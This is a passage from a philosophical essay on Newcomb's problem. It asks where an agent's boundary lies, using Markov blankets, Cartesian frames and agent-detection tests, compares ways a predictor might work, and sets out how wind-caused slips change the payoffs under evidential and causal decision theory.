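A Markov blanket is a set of variables that makes inside and outside statistically independent once we know the values of those variables. If I stands for the inside, X for the outside and B for the blanket, then

P(I, X | B) = P(I | B) × P(X | B).

Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018), in *The Markov blankets of life*, use the living cell as an example. The cell's interior and its surroundings affect each other only through the states of its boundary, which form its Markov blanket. They divide a blanket into sensory states, which carry influence inwards, and active states, which carry it outwards.

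For Nora, suppose that these are the only causal links during the game:

- the page → what Nora reads → her brain
- the room → what she sees of the room → her brain
- her brain → her hands → where the boxes end up

If only her brain is inside, the blanket consists of what she reads, what she sees of the room and what her hands do. Once we know those three things, knowing the state of her brain gives us no more information about the page, the room or the position of the boxes. We can also put the page and what she reads inside, which leaves a blanket of what she sees of the room and what her hands do. Both blankets satisfy the definition, so the same diagram allows the notebook to be inside or outside.

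The predictor complicates this, because the contents of the opaque box and the current state of Nora's brain both depend on what her brain was like a week ago. Among players who take only the opaque box, those who nearly took both may be more likely to find it empty. A player's brain may therefore contain information about the money even when we know everything the player sees and does. To make the brain and the box's contents independent again, we have to add to the blanket the earlier state that the predictor examined.

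Critics of Markov blankets often complain that they are too easy to find. Kirchhoff and colleagues work with the free energy principle, a theory on which living things persist by keeping what they sense within expected bounds. They admit that even a pair of coupled pendulums has a Markov blanket, but reply that only an organism can adjust how its senses and movements connect it to its surroundings. This separates organisms from pendulums, but it doesn't settle whether the notebook is part of Nora. She can make these adjustments either way, and Kirchhoff and colleagues accept that a living system's boundary may include parts of its environment.

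*One person's modus ponens* (2022) treats the abundance of blankets as an advantage. As the number of variables grows, the probability of finding a blanket between parts of a system approaches one, if we allow "soft blankets" that separate the parts only approximately. This helps a theory meant to apply to every system, but it makes a blanket less useful for deciding whether the notebook is part of Nora. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) raises the opposite worry, that a system may lack a blanket even when its inside and outside aren't directly connected.

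The dispute is partly about whether a blanket is a feature of the world or of a model. Baltieri (2021), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, summarises an article written with Jelle Bruineberg and others that distinguishes "Pearl blankets" from "Friston blankets". Pearl blankets are tools for drawing inferences from a statistical model, while Friston blankets are supposed to be real boundaries between agents and their environments. Supporters have described blankets in both ways. *Multiscale integration* calls the formalism a "principled account" of what constitutes a system, but *Is the Free-Energy Principle a Formal Theory of Semantics?* says we use a blanket to "stipulatively individuate" one. If we stipulate where the blanket lies, it cannot also be evidence of where the system's boundary is.

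*The empire strikes back* (2021) replies that both kinds of blanket are the same construct in different mathematical settings, one static and the other changing over time. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) also attributes many of the objections to an earlier focus on static blankets, which don't suit a flame or an organism that exchanges matter with its surroundings. A moving blanket could explain how the notebook becomes part of Nora when she opens it and stops being part of her when she puts it away, but we would still need a way to choose between two blankets while the notebook is open.

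### Cartesian frames

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) allows for several boundaries from the start. A Cartesian frame is a table with the agent's options as rows and the states of the environment as columns, where each cell contains the possible world assigned to that pair. The paper's first example is Newcomb's problem.

If the notebook is part of the environment, Nora's frame is as follows.

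| Nora's option | Page says "Take only the opaque box" | Page says "Take both" |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the page | Takes the opaque box | Takes both |
| Do the opposite | Takes both | Takes the opaque box |
| Ignore the page and one-box | Takes the opaque box | Takes the opaque box |
| Ignore the page and two-box | Takes both | Takes both |

If we treat Nora and the notebook as one agent, each option determines both what is written on the page and how she responds to it. The table then has a single column and, after we delete duplicate rows, four rows, one for each combination of a page and an act. Garrabrant and colleagues call this change "internalizing" a choice and the opposite change "externalizing" it. Nora alone is a subagent of the larger agent, as one player is of a team.

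Where the boundary is drawn changes what the agent controls and what it observes, as Garrabrant's earlier *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* defines those terms. An agent controls a fact if one of its options guarantees the fact and another rules it out. It observes a fact if, for any two of its options, it also has the option of following the first when the fact holds and the second when it does not. Garrabrant proves that an agent cannot both observe and control the same fact, as long as the environment has at least one possible state. If the notebook is outside the boundary, Nora observes what the page says but does not control it. Including the notebook gives a larger agent, which controls what the page says but does not observe it.

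One objection is that the framework doesn't say which frame to use. We could even swap the rows and columns, so that the notebook is the agent, with the possible contents of the page as its options, and Nora is its environment. Garrabrant answers that a frame is only one way of dividing up the world, and that the theory is meant to relate these divisions to one another. That is a reasonable aim, but someone who wants to know what the predictor forecasts must choose a frame on other grounds.

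Newcomb's problem is also hard to fit with the assumption that any option can be combined with any state. The usual table has a cell in which the player takes both boxes and finds the million, but this could never happen with a perfect predictor. Garrabrant and colleagues leave adding probabilities to future work, so their frames can't yet be used to distinguish a very good predictor from a poor one.

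### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

Kenton and colleagues, who want to identify agents in AI systems, define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. In their main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The ground is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The mouse therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it chooses right, and 0.3 if it chooses left.

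Now suppose the experimenters make the cheese appear on the left 90% of the time and let the mouse learn this. If it switches to going left, it has adapted. Kenton and colleagues also check that the adaptation stops when they cut the link between the mouse's choice and its later position. If the mouse kept responding to the cheese when its choice made no difference, it would not be responding in order to get the cheese.

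We could test whether Nora is an agent by announcing that the million will now go to players predicted to take both boxes. If she crosses out the old instruction and decides to take both, she is an agent. The notebook alone would never change its instruction, so it fails. Kenton and colleagues say the same about an existing thermostat, which would not adapt if someone changed the heater so that it cooled the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent.

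If Nora obeys the page whatever she hears, she is like the thermostat, and the agent has to include the Nora of a month ago, who would have written a different instruction if the rules had been different. The boundary then extends into the past as well as across the table. But the method in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* doesn't use information about how a system came to exist, so the two approaches may give different results for Nora.

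The test sometimes merges agents that we would want to keep separate. When Kenton and colleagues apply it to a person and a robot with identical goals, it assigns all their decisions to a single agent. They regard this as an error and hope to correct it. Until they do, the test would also merge Nora with a friend who replaced her notebook and wanted only what she wanted. The same could happen with the two halves of a divided brain if both wanted the same thing.

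A deeper difficulty is that what the test counts as a decision depends on which variables the model includes. If a decision is missing, the test labels its direct effects as decisions instead. Suppose Nora's resolve causes her hands to move, and her hands move the boxes. If the model includes all three, the decision is her resolve. If we leave out her resolve, the decision is the movement of her hands, and if we leave out her hands too, it is where the boxes end up. These three models correspond to forecasts of the decision, the body and the region.

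Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this and advise choosing variables that represent things the modeller cares about, with a clear way to measure each one and change it from outside. The position of the boxes easily meets the second requirement, but a silent resolve hardly does. Whoever set up the game might still care about the resolve, so the advice doesn't settle which forecast the predictor makes.

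### One boundary or several?

Only the skin gives nearly every player a single boundary that anyone can find, but there is no general reason to think it is the right one. Under the other proposals, the notebook can fall inside or outside the agent, depending on which predictions, variables or options we start with, so none of them gives a boundary that holds for every purpose.

The choice of boundary can depend on the purpose of the game, so it isn't arbitrary. If the organisers want to reward players for a policy adopted in advance, they have good reason to include the notebook, because Nora recorded her policy there. If they want to find out how players reason under pressure, the notebook is an outside aid, and they might ban it.

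Suppose the prankster changed the page after the predictor had read the original and put the million in the opaque box. Nora takes both boxes and leaves with $1,001,000. If the notebook was part of the agent, the predictor judged the agent correctly, and the prankster then altered the agent. If the notebook was part of the surroundings, the agent never changed, and the predictor failed to foresee what she would read.

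## How much of the world must the predictor model?

To foresee that the prankster would change Nora's notebook, the predictor would have had to study the prankster as well as Nora. Neither statistics about people like Nora nor a scan of her brain would reveal the prank, but a simulation of her whole neighbourhood might. Each method requires a model of a different part of the world, which limits the events the predictor can forecast.

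### Statistics about similar people

Neal describes a predictor who uses only present-day technology, sorting players into categories and relying on records of what earlier players in each category did. One category might contain people born in North America who have never taken a philosophy course, are under 180 cm tall and have a brain volume above 1,300 cm³. Four such yes-or-no attributes give 16 categories. An attribute can be useful for prediction without influencing the choice. Height probably doesn't affect how people reason about boxes, but it is evidence of a player's sex, which might affect it.

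The predictor must know what fraction of each category would take one box. Asking people is unreliable, because what they say about a hypothetical game often differs from what they do in a real one. The predictor therefore lies to them:

1. Choose an accuracy to advertise, say 70%.
2. Recruit a sample of people and tell them that they face a predictor with this accuracy. Bribe others to say that the predictor was right about them.
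3. Record which boxes the sample takes.
4. Work out whether these records would allow forecasts as accurate as advertised. If not, advertise a lower figure to a new sample and repeat.

Once the advertised accuracy is also achievable, the real games can begin.

Forecasting the more common choice in each group of people is usually not enough, because Neal wants the same accuracy for one-boxers and two-boxers. In one example, 80% of people belong to a first group, in which 5% would take one box, and 20% belong to a second group, in which 55% would. A predictor that forecasts two-boxing for everyone in the first group and one-boxing for everyone in the second is right for 73.3% of one-boxers and 89.4% of two-boxers. If it also forecasts one-boxing for a random 13.9% of the first group, its accuracy is 77.0% for both.

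An example with three groups allows at most 70.7%. In another, a tenth of the population belongs to a group in which 40% take one box, and everyone outside the group takes both. The best accuracy is then 94.1%, which the predictor achieves by forecasting one-boxing for 94.1% of the group, although most of its members take both boxes. The forecast for these players is part of a policy that works across the whole population, not the predictor's best guess about what they will do.

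Neal chose these numbers to illustrate the arithmetic, but he also reports real data. In 1992, the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a program from MIT had analysed their earlier choices in the session and predicted their next one. In the Newcomb problem that followed, 65% took one box. The program did not exist, but Shafir and Tversky later found a simple rule based on the earlier choices that would have correctly predicted 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. These figures are probably too high, because Shafir and Tversky picked the rule using the same 40 people's answers.

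A predictor that uses statistics can forecast whichever event its records describe. A list of the boxes that left the table includes the occasional box moved by a seizure or a gust of wind, while a list of what people said they had decided does not. But the predictor could not use either list to identify a player who was about to have a seizure, unless it grouped players by whether they had epilepsy. So for most players, it would make almost no difference whether the predictor forecast the player's decision, the body's movements or what happened in the surrounding region.

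### Why Neal takes both boxes against statistics

Neal recommends taking both boxes when the predictor works from categories. His argument starts from the case of a lesion that causes both smoking and cancer. Nearly everyone agrees that a person who enjoys smoking should smoke in that case. Defenders of EDT can agree, because a smoker who notices a craving already has evidence of the lesion, and smoking adds no further evidence. Neal therefore imagines a lesion that affects people's rule for making decisions instead of their desires. With no craving to notice, the decision to smoke is evidence of cancer, but Neal would still smoke.

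His next step is an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes a single forecast for everyone. If most people in the population would take one box, every opaque box contains the million. Otherwise, every opaque box is empty. Suppose the players know that 80% of people make the same choice, but not which choice it is. A player who thinks both possibilities equally likely, and considers herself typical, can work out the probability of finding the million if she takes one box:

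(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

If she takes both boxes, the same calculation gives 0.2, so EDT favours one-boxing. Yet every two-boxer leaves with $1,000 more than every one-boxer, because all the opaque boxes have the same contents. One-boxers often ask two-boxers why they aren't rich, but here that question doesn't count against two-boxing. The predictor has also forecast only what most people would do, not what this player will do.

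In the standard problem, the forecasts differ from player to player, and one-boxers are richer on average. Neal argues that this should not change the decision. He imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, diet and reading. The predictor is right 80% of the time, perhaps by looking at church membership lists, library loans or bowling scores. Neal thinks a player who knew exactly how these things connected her choice to the forecast should clearly take both boxes. Because this holds whatever the connections are, he concludes that she should also take both when she doesn't know them.

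The philosopher Arif Ahmed rejects this kind of inference. The player's choice is a sign of what is in the box only until she learns about the connections, so Ahmed regards the situations before and after as different problems, which may have different answers. Neal replies that EDT would apparently advise someone to pay for a test for the lesion and then smoke whatever the result, which he finds clearly irrational. This will persuade people who share his intuition, but someone who accepts Ahmed's distinction could also accept the advice to pay.

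### A scan of the brain

A scan gives the predictor information about this particular player. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (Aaronson 2013) discusses how well scans have predicted simple choices. In the 1970s, Benjamin Libet recorded electrical activity that built up in people's brains up to a second and a half before they decided to flick a finger. He didn't establish how often the same activity occurred without a flick, so it was unclear how well the activity could predict one. A later study by Soon and colleagues used brain scans to predict which of two buttons people would press, and was right about 60% of the time, four or more seconds in advance.

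An accuracy of 60% is well above EDT's threshold for one-boxing, provided it is the same for both choices. But reaching it may not require a scanner. Aaronson wrote a program that asked people to press G or H in any order and guessed the next key from patterns in the previous ones, and it was regularly right about 70% of the time. Soon and colleagues tried to rule out such patterns by leaving long delays between trials, and Aaronson would like to see the two methods compared directly.

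Four seconds is also very little time to think about Newcomb's problem. A scan taken before the player starts to deliberate could help forecast what the body will do if a seizure was already beginning, but it would not show a stroke that had not started or an argument the player had not yet thought of.

If a more detailed scan measured the strength of every connection between the player's brain cells, the result would be unlike any earlier player's. Neal argues that even sophisticated statistics would then be of little use. The predictor would have to know how brains work and calculate what this one would do.

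### A simulation of the player's thoughts

Neal thinks that an accuracy of, say, 99.99% would require such a calculation. A player's choice may depend on whether a certain memory happens to surface, or whether a pencil breaks in the middle of a sum. His imagined predictor works as follows:

1. The predictor measures the player's brain and body in great detail.
2. A computer simulates the player's deliberation, and the room around the player, faster than real time.
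3. The predictor puts the million in the opaque box if the simulated player takes one box, and leaves it empty otherwise.
4. The real player enters the room and starts to think.

Neal assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of. If functionalism is true, the simulated player is conscious and its thoughts feel just like the real player's. Someone wondering which boxes to take therefore cannot tell whether they are the real player or the simulated one.

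This uncertainty changes what CDT recommends. If you are the real player, taking one box instead of two costs you $1,000, because the boxes are already filled. If you are the simulated player, "taking" one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box. Suppose you think each is equally likely, and that you want the real player to have the money in either case. The expected advantage of taking one box is then

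1/2 × (−$1,000) + 1/2 × $1,000,000 = $499,500.

So CDT recommends one-boxing. Nothing has to influence the past, because the simulated player chooses before the predictor fills the box. If both players reason this way, the real player gets $999,000 more than if both had two-boxed.

The argument fails if the simulated player doesn't care what happens to the real one. Each player should then choose as if they were real, and CDT again recommends taking both boxes. Neal considers such indifference bizarre in someone who has almost the same thoughts as the real player and can never rule out being that player.

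Neal also concedes that the case may not be a true Newcomb problem, because the player is no longer sure that the choice comes after the predictor fills the boxes. If that disqualifies it, he would conclude that a Newcomb problem with near-perfect prediction is impossible. Either way, the predictor forecasts the real player's decision by observing the decision that the simulated player has already made.

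### Who are "you"?

Neal (2006) gives a shorter version of the argument in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*. He says he wrote a paper on the idea twenty years earlier, but *Mind* rejected it. He adds that the simulated player's sympathies would not matter if the player had always intended to give the money to charity.

Neal credits Aaronson with having the same idea independently. In the blog post *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, Aaronson defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour. He says a perfect simulation of you is you, just as a perfect simulation of multiplication is multiplication. If the predictor is running such a simulation, you lead a "double life" inside the predictor's head, and you should take one box.

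Aaronson calls the prediction "you-complete", which means anyone who can predict how many boxes you will take can predict everything else about you. To show why, he imagines a player who resents the predictor and remembers a patronising counsellor from summer camp. The player counts the letters in "Camp Kirkville, Andrew, candy bar", gets 27, and takes one box because 27 is odd. To forecast this choice reliably, the predictor would have to know which childhood memories the player would recall.

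Under Aaronson's definition, a player can be in two places at once, so no single body or brain contains all of the player. Neal disagrees that the real and simulated players are one person who must always make the same choice. He supposes that the predictor runs three simulations and follows the majority, and that every player, real or simulated, can randomise independently. The best policy is then to take one box with probability 0.99983, which is worth about $1,000,000.08. This is eight cents more than always taking one box, because the real player occasionally takes both boxes while most of the simulated players take one.

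The gain is tiny, but it would be impossible if all four players had to choose alike. This is still a weak objection to Aaronson, because his claim was about perfect simulations, and a simulation whose coins land differently from the real player's is not a perfect copy.

### Does accurate prediction need a copy?

Wolfgang, a reader commenting on Aaronson's post, objected that the predictor has to forecast only which boxes the player will take, which might require modeling only a small part of the brain. Aaronson answered that a player could base the choice on any memory or feeling. Another reader doubted that people can do this, since their computing power is limited. Aaronson then clarified that the predictor needs to predict only the choice and whatever it might depend on. He still thought this would create another instance of the player, at least at the moment of choosing.

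Wolfgang later pointed out that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor would only have to check whether the player knew and accepted it, without running a simulation. A player who realised this would do better to take both boxes.

Wolfgang is right about players who have already made up their minds. Suppose that 99% of players have a fixed policy, which a questionnaire reveals, and the other 1% are undecided. If the predictor follows the questionnaire for the first group and tosses a coin for the second, it is right in 99.5% of games without simulating anyone.

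Neal could reply that an undecided player would know she was undecided. She would then expect the forecast to be no better than a coin toss in her case, which violates his condition that nothing the player knows should affect how reliable the forecast is. The reply is correct, but it shows that high accuracy alone does not require a simulation. A simulation is needed because the forecast must also be just as reliable for undecided players as for everyone else.

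Neal wrote in 2006 that anyone who wants to treat Newcomb's problem as a paradox should at least hint at how accurate forecasts could arise without simulation or backward causation. The questionnaire meets this challenge for players with a fixed policy, but not for a player who changes her mind every few minutes.

### A simulation of everything nearby

Even a simulation of the player's thoughts has to include some of the surroundings. Neal says the predictor would need detailed knowledge of the room, and nothing outside the room should be able to affect it. Aaronson is willing to imagine a predictor who simulates the player's whole environment. One of his readers asked about a player who takes advice from friends, since the predictor might then have to model those friends and their friends too.

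A predictor who forecasts the decision needs to know about the surroundings only where they affect the player's thinking. One who forecasts the region also needs to know about anything that could move the boxes. One reason to forecast the region is that the payout depends on where the boxes go, so a player who decides on one box but ends up with both gets the contents of both. Another is that the predictor's reputation rests on what observers have seen. They can see which boxes crossed the line but not what the player decided, so the player trusts the predictor because of its record of getting the boxes right.

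This last point is weaker than it looks, because in ordinary games the boxes go where the player decides to put them, so a good record of predicting where the boxes go is also a good record of predicting decisions. Nozick's rule about conscious randomising also counts against the view that the predictor forecasts the region, because the rule depends on how the player chooses.

To forecast the region with certainty, the predictor would also need data on everything whose influence could reach the boxes before the game ends. Because no influence travels faster than light, this means everything inside a sphere around the boxes. The sphere's radius is the distance light travels between the forecast and the end of the game, or about 300,000 km for each second.

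| Time from forecast to end of game | Radius of the sphere | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | About 600,000 km | The Earth and the Moon |
| 1 hour | About 7.2 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun | The Sun and Jupiter, but not Saturn |
| 1 week | About 1,200 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun | Every planet in the solar system |

A predictor standing next to the boxes could not even collect these data in time. Information about an influence from the edge of the sphere travels no faster than the influence itself, so both would arrive just as the game ended. A perfectly sealed room would solve the problem, but Neal notes that perfect isolation may be impossible.

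If Gardner's correspondent Fredericks was right that a light signal could sway the player, forecasting the decision with certainty would require modeling almost as much of the world as forecasting the region. The region requires more only because the predictor must also allow for events that move the boxes without changing the player's mind, including any that happen after the decision.

Newcomb's problem doesn't require certainty, and a predictor that can occasionally be wrong needs to model much less of the world. Suppose that accidents move a box in one game out of a thousand, and that a predictor forecasts every decision correctly but ignores accidents. Its forecasts will still match the final position of the boxes 99.9% of the time. Modelling the weather, the building and the neighbours could improve this by at most a tenth of a percentage point, and preventing some accidents by shutting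 the window might help nearly as much.

### Could physics protect the player from prediction?

Even a predictor who modelled half the solar system might be unable to forecast what one person will do. In his 2013 essay, Aaronson asks whether quantum physics limits how well anyone could predict a human brain. Roughly, he calls a system predictable if some physically possible technology would let an outside observer learn enough about it, without destroying it, to calculate reliable probabilities for what it will do.

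By this standard, ordinary randomness does not make a person unpredictable. Aaronson's blog post shows why it would not defeat Newcomb's predictor either. Suppose a player takes one box with probability p, and the predictor, knowing p, fills the opaque box with the same probability. The player can expect

pM + (1 − p)K,

which is largest when p is 1. The predictor thus needs to know only the probability, and not how the coin will land.

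The predictor could fail if nobody could work out the probability of the agent's choice. Quantum mechanics gives the probability of any measurement result for a system in a known state. But according to the no-cloning theorem, nobody can copy an unknown quantum state perfectly. If people's choices depended on such states in their brains, a predictor might be unable to learn the states without disturbing or destroying the brain. Aaronson calls this Knightian uncertainty, the economists' term for uncertainty that people have no agreed way to express as a probability. He traces it to microscopic details of the universe's initial conditions.

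Aaronson himself calls this speculation. He remains sceptical of the picture and claims only that it is sensible and that evidence could refute it, by showing that brains are as predictable as digital computers with random-number generators. He holds that known physics and biology leave open whether brains are that predictable.

Neal likewise leaves open whether thought depends only on coarse features of the brain, which a predictor could measure without doing harm. He guesses that a simulation could produce a conscious being very like the player, but that for some players that being would often choose differently.

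If such a limit exists, a predictor who cannot forecast the decision usually cannot forecast the body or the region either, because where the boxes end up usually depends on what the player decides. Statistical prediction would still work about as well, because it doesn't require knowing the state of anyone's brain.

### Sam on the roof

Some forecasts about a person require no knowledge of the person's mind. In an online forum discussion, one participant gave the example of Sam, who climbs onto a roof, steps off and falls. A predictor would have to know a good deal about Sam to forecast that he would climb up and step off, but it needs only ballistics to forecast the fall once he has stepped off. If the roof is five metres high, he will reach the ground in about one second.

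The calculation would be the same if Sam had tripped or if someone had pushed him. It predicts what his body will do, but nobody would call it a copy of Sam, so Aaronson needs his claim that whoever can predict the choice of boxes can predict everything else about the player. A predictor who knows that the table is about to tip both boxes over the line can forecast where they will end up without knowing who is playing.

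## If a gust of wind moves the box, has anyone chosen?

A gust of wind can leave a player with both boxes in at least three ways. In each case, the player decides to take only the opaque box and keeps whatever is on their side of the line when the bell rings.

- The player pulls the opaque box over the line, and a gust blows the transparent box into the player's lap.
- As the player reaches out, a gust pushes the player's arm, which sweeps both boxes over the line.
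- A gust chills the player, who remembers the heating bill, changes their mind and pulls both boxes over the line.

The table shows which forecast would be correct in each game, and what the player gets if the predictor made it.

| | Forecast of the decision | Forecast of the body | Forecast of the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gust moves the box | One box: $1,001,000 | One box: $1,001,000 | Both boxes: $1,000 |
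| The gust pushes the arm | One box: $1,001,000 | One box: $1,001,000 | Both boxes: $1,000 |
| The gust chills the player | Both boxes: $1,000 | Both boxes: $1,000 | Both boxes: $1,000 |

The chill changes the player's mind, so it affects all three forecasts. A predictor who didn't foresee it, and so put the million in the box, was wrong about the decision. But a predictor who forecast the decision and knew nothing about the other two gusts made no mistake.

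The case of the pushed arm is less clear. A forecast of the body covers only movements caused from inside the body, and the wind caused this one. But the chill also started outside the body, so "inside" has to refer to the immediate cause. If the gust had only startled the player, and the arm had jerked by reflex, the player's own muscles would have moved the boxes. A correct forecast of the body would then be "both boxes", as it would for a seizure, although the player never decided to take both.

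### Deciding, trying and moving

*Options for Decision Theory* (Mullen 2018) divides an action into a decision, an attempt and an outward act. In its example, Mary straps down Benny's right arm without his noticing and then tells him to raise it. Benny decides to raise it and tries, and his nerves fire and his muscles contract a little, but the arm stays where it is. By contrast, when the wind pushes the player's arm, the arm sweeps both boxes over the line without the player deciding or trying to take both.

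On this account, nobody decided to take both boxes when the wind moved the box or the arm. Whether the player chose anything depends on what the options were. Mullen holds that people choose an option by carrying it out, so someone chooses to bet on black by betting, not by intending to bet. If the options were to take one box or to take both, the player with the pushed arm decided to take one box but never did, and did not take both in any ordinary sense either, so chose neither. If the options were decisions, the player had already chosen before the wind blew.

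### Are the options decisions or acts?

Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, argues that a person's options at a given moment are the decisions they can make at that moment. In his example, a hiker called Jane reaches a fast-flowing creek. Wading across is the best thing she can do, but she seriously doubts that she can do it. When we calculate the expected value of wading across, we assume that she reaches the other side, so we give no weight to the possibility that worries her, which is that she tries and fails. Hedden instead evaluates her decision to cross, which might or might not get her across.

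The wind creates the same difficulty for a player who follows EDT. Suppose the predictor is right about 99% of decisions, and there is a 10% chance that the wind reverses the outcome, either by bringing the player the transparent box she left behind or by carrying off the one she took. If she thinks she is equally likely to decide either way, the expected payoff given that she ends up with only the opaque box is $892,000. If she is 99% sure that she will decide on both, it falls to about $92,000, because the wind would then probably be the reason she ended up with one box. To work out what to decide, she needs the expected payoff given that she decides on one box, which is $990,100 in both cases.

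Hedden also argues that two people with the same beliefs and desires must have the same options, even if only one of them could cross the creek. Koon (2020), in *Options Must Be External*, replies that outside events can prevent decisions too. For anyone about to decide something, we can imagine a person in exactly the same mental state whom a bus will hit before they can decide. So if people in the same mental state must have the same options, and nobody has an option they can't carry out, then nobody ever has any options.

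Koon therefore lets options depend on the world outside the mind. For Koon, an option specifies what the person does over a short interval with every muscle and mental faculty they control. It can be no more precise than that control, so moving a hand six micrometres and moving it seven are not separate options for someone who can't control their hand that finely. If the wind is about to push the player's arm, pulling over just one box is not an option, whether or not the player knows it. A gust that moves the transparent box afterwards doesn't remove any option.

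Mullen agrees with Hedden that options are typically decisions, but adds that the player must be certain that she can make them. This suits a player who knows about the wind, since she can be certain that she can decide on one box without being certain that her arm will move as she intends. Mullen admits that this view conflicts with how we ordinarily speak. Koon's account is closer to ordinary speech, but a player who follows it must still allow for gusts she can't foresee. Neither account counts the final position of the boxes as an option, so a predictor who forecasts the region forecasts something the player can only influence.

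If a predictor forecasts the decision, the player still can't profit by deciding on one box and then taking both. The philosopher Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, which Hedden discusses, suggests why. Someone offers you a large sum for deciding now to drink a mild poison later, and will pay even if you never drink it. You can't earn the money, because you know you would change your mind, and you can't decide to do what you believe you won't do. Likewise, a player who plans to take both boxes has decided on both. An unplanned event, such as a gust of wind, can still make the outcome differ from the decision.

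### What the wind does to the expected payoffs

Let w be the probability that the wind reverses the outcome, whichever way the player decides. The player gets the contents of the opaque box in any case, so the wind affects only who gets the transparent one. If the predictor forecasts the decision, and is right with probability r, the expected payoffs are:

- Decide on one box: rM + wK
- Decide on both boxes: (1 − r)M + (1 − w)K

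Deciding on one box is therefore better news by

(2r − 1)M − (1 − 2w)K.

If the predictor forecasts the region, r is the probability of being right about where the boxes end up. The player who decides on one box gets the usual one-boxer's prospects when the wind is calm, and the usual two-boxer's when it isn't:

- Decide on one box: (1 − w)rM + w[(1 − r)M + K]
- Decide on both boxes: (1 − w)[(1 − r)M + K] + wrM

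The difference is now

(1 − 2w)[(2r − 1)M − K].

With r = 0.99 and w = 0.1, the payoffs are as follows.

| | Predictor forecasts the decision | Predictor forecasts the region |
|---|---|---|
| Player decides on one box | $990,100 | $892,100 |
| Player decides on both boxes | $10,900 | $108,900 |
| Advantage of deciding on one box | $979,200 | $783,200 |

EDT recommends deciding on one box in both games, but the player's winnings can differ greatly. If the wind blows the transparent box over to a player who decided on one box, she probably gets $1,001,000 when the predictor forecast her decision, and probably $1,000 when the predictor forecast the region. It is also harder to predict the region with 99% accuracy, because the predictor has to foresee the wind.

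Once w exceeds one half, EDT's advice depends on what the predictor forecasts. At w = 0.6, EDT favours deciding on one box by $980,200 if the predictor forecasts the decision. If the predictor forecasts the region, EDT favours deciding on both boxes by $195,800, because the wind will probably remove the transparent box and the predictor will probably have foreseen that only the opaque one would be left.

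CDT gives the same advice in both games, because the decision can't change what is in the opaque box, whatever the predictor forecast. Deciding on both boxes changes the chance of getting the transparent one from w to 1 − w, so it is worth (1 − 2w)K more than deciding on one box, or $800 when w is 0.1. CDT therefore recommends deciding on both boxes as long as w is below one half. At w = 0.6, it recommends deciding on one box, for an expected gain of $200. If the predictor forecasts the region, each theory then gives the advice the other usually gives.

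When the wind is almost certain to reverse the outcome, the player can't decide to end up with only the opaque box if she believes she would fail. She can still decide which boxes to pull over the line, and these formulas evaluate that decision.

### Would the player stand by the decision?

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a form of EDT in *The Logic of Decision*. In the 1983 edition he added a test, ratifiability, which Rabinowicz (1985) set out to explain and question. The player supposes that she has finally decided on an act, and works out how likely each forecast would be in that case. Her decision is ratifiable if, given those probabilities, performing that act would be at least as good as performing any other.

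The test requires that a player could decide one thing and do another. If deciding to take one box guaranteed that she took one box, she couldn't ask how she would fare if she decided that and took both. But Jeffrey points out in *Decision* that you may "bungle" an attempt to carry out your choice. A gust of wind could also make the outcome differ from the decision. If r = 0.99 and a predictor who forecasts decisions ignores the wind, the expected payoffs for each combination of decision and outcome are as follows.

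| | Only the opaque box crosses the line | Both boxes cross the line |
|---|---|---|
| Decision forecast; player decided on one box | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| Decision forecast; player decided on both boxes | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| Region forecast; player decided either way | $990,000 | $11,000 |

If the predictor forecasts the decision, a player who has decided on one box would get $1,000 more by ending up with both, so only the decision to take both boxes is ratifiable. With this test, Jeffrey's theory agrees with CDT while still using only conditional probabilities. But if the predictor forecasts the region, deciding to take one box is ratifiable and deciding to take both is not. Unlike the result of the plain EDT calculation for light winds, the result of the ratifiability test depends on what the predictor forecasts.

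In *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, Armendt (1988) argues against EDT using a case with the same structure, constructed by Bas van Fraassen. Two prisoners who think alike must each choose whether to betray the other. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Each may also slip, betraying after deciding not to or the reverse, and when one slips the other tends to slip in the same way. So even when a prisoner knows what she has decided, her act is evidence about the other's act. If she has decided to stay silent, actually staying silent is evidence that the other prisoner will too, so the test no longer favours betrayal. CDT always favours betrayal, because neither slip causes the other.

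Ellery Eells and Elliott Sober defended EDT by requiring slips to be random with respect to the outcome. They argued that someone who believes their act will match the outcome whatever they decide shouldn't be applying standards of rational choice. Armendt answers that this is true only in the extreme case where deliberation makes no difference. When w is 0.1, the player's decision settles which boxes she gets in nine games out of ten, even if the predictor foresees every gust. She still has something to decide, so Armendt's answer is persuasive.

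Armendt also objects to ratifiability in a case without any slips. A reliable predictor has forecast only whether the player will choose option C.

| | Predictor forecast C | Predictor did not forecast C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 2 |

A player who settles on A or B will think that the predictor probably didn't forecast C, and will then prefer B. One who settles on C will think that the predictor probably did, and will prefer A, so only B is ratifiable. But CDT recommends A to a player who starts out more than 50% confident that the predictor forecast C. Eells and William Harper considered this a fault in CDT. Armendt thinks A is the right choice for such a player. He thinks that remaining happy with a choice after making it is pleasant but isn't what makes the choice correct. He acknowledges that the disagreement rests on conflicting intuitions.

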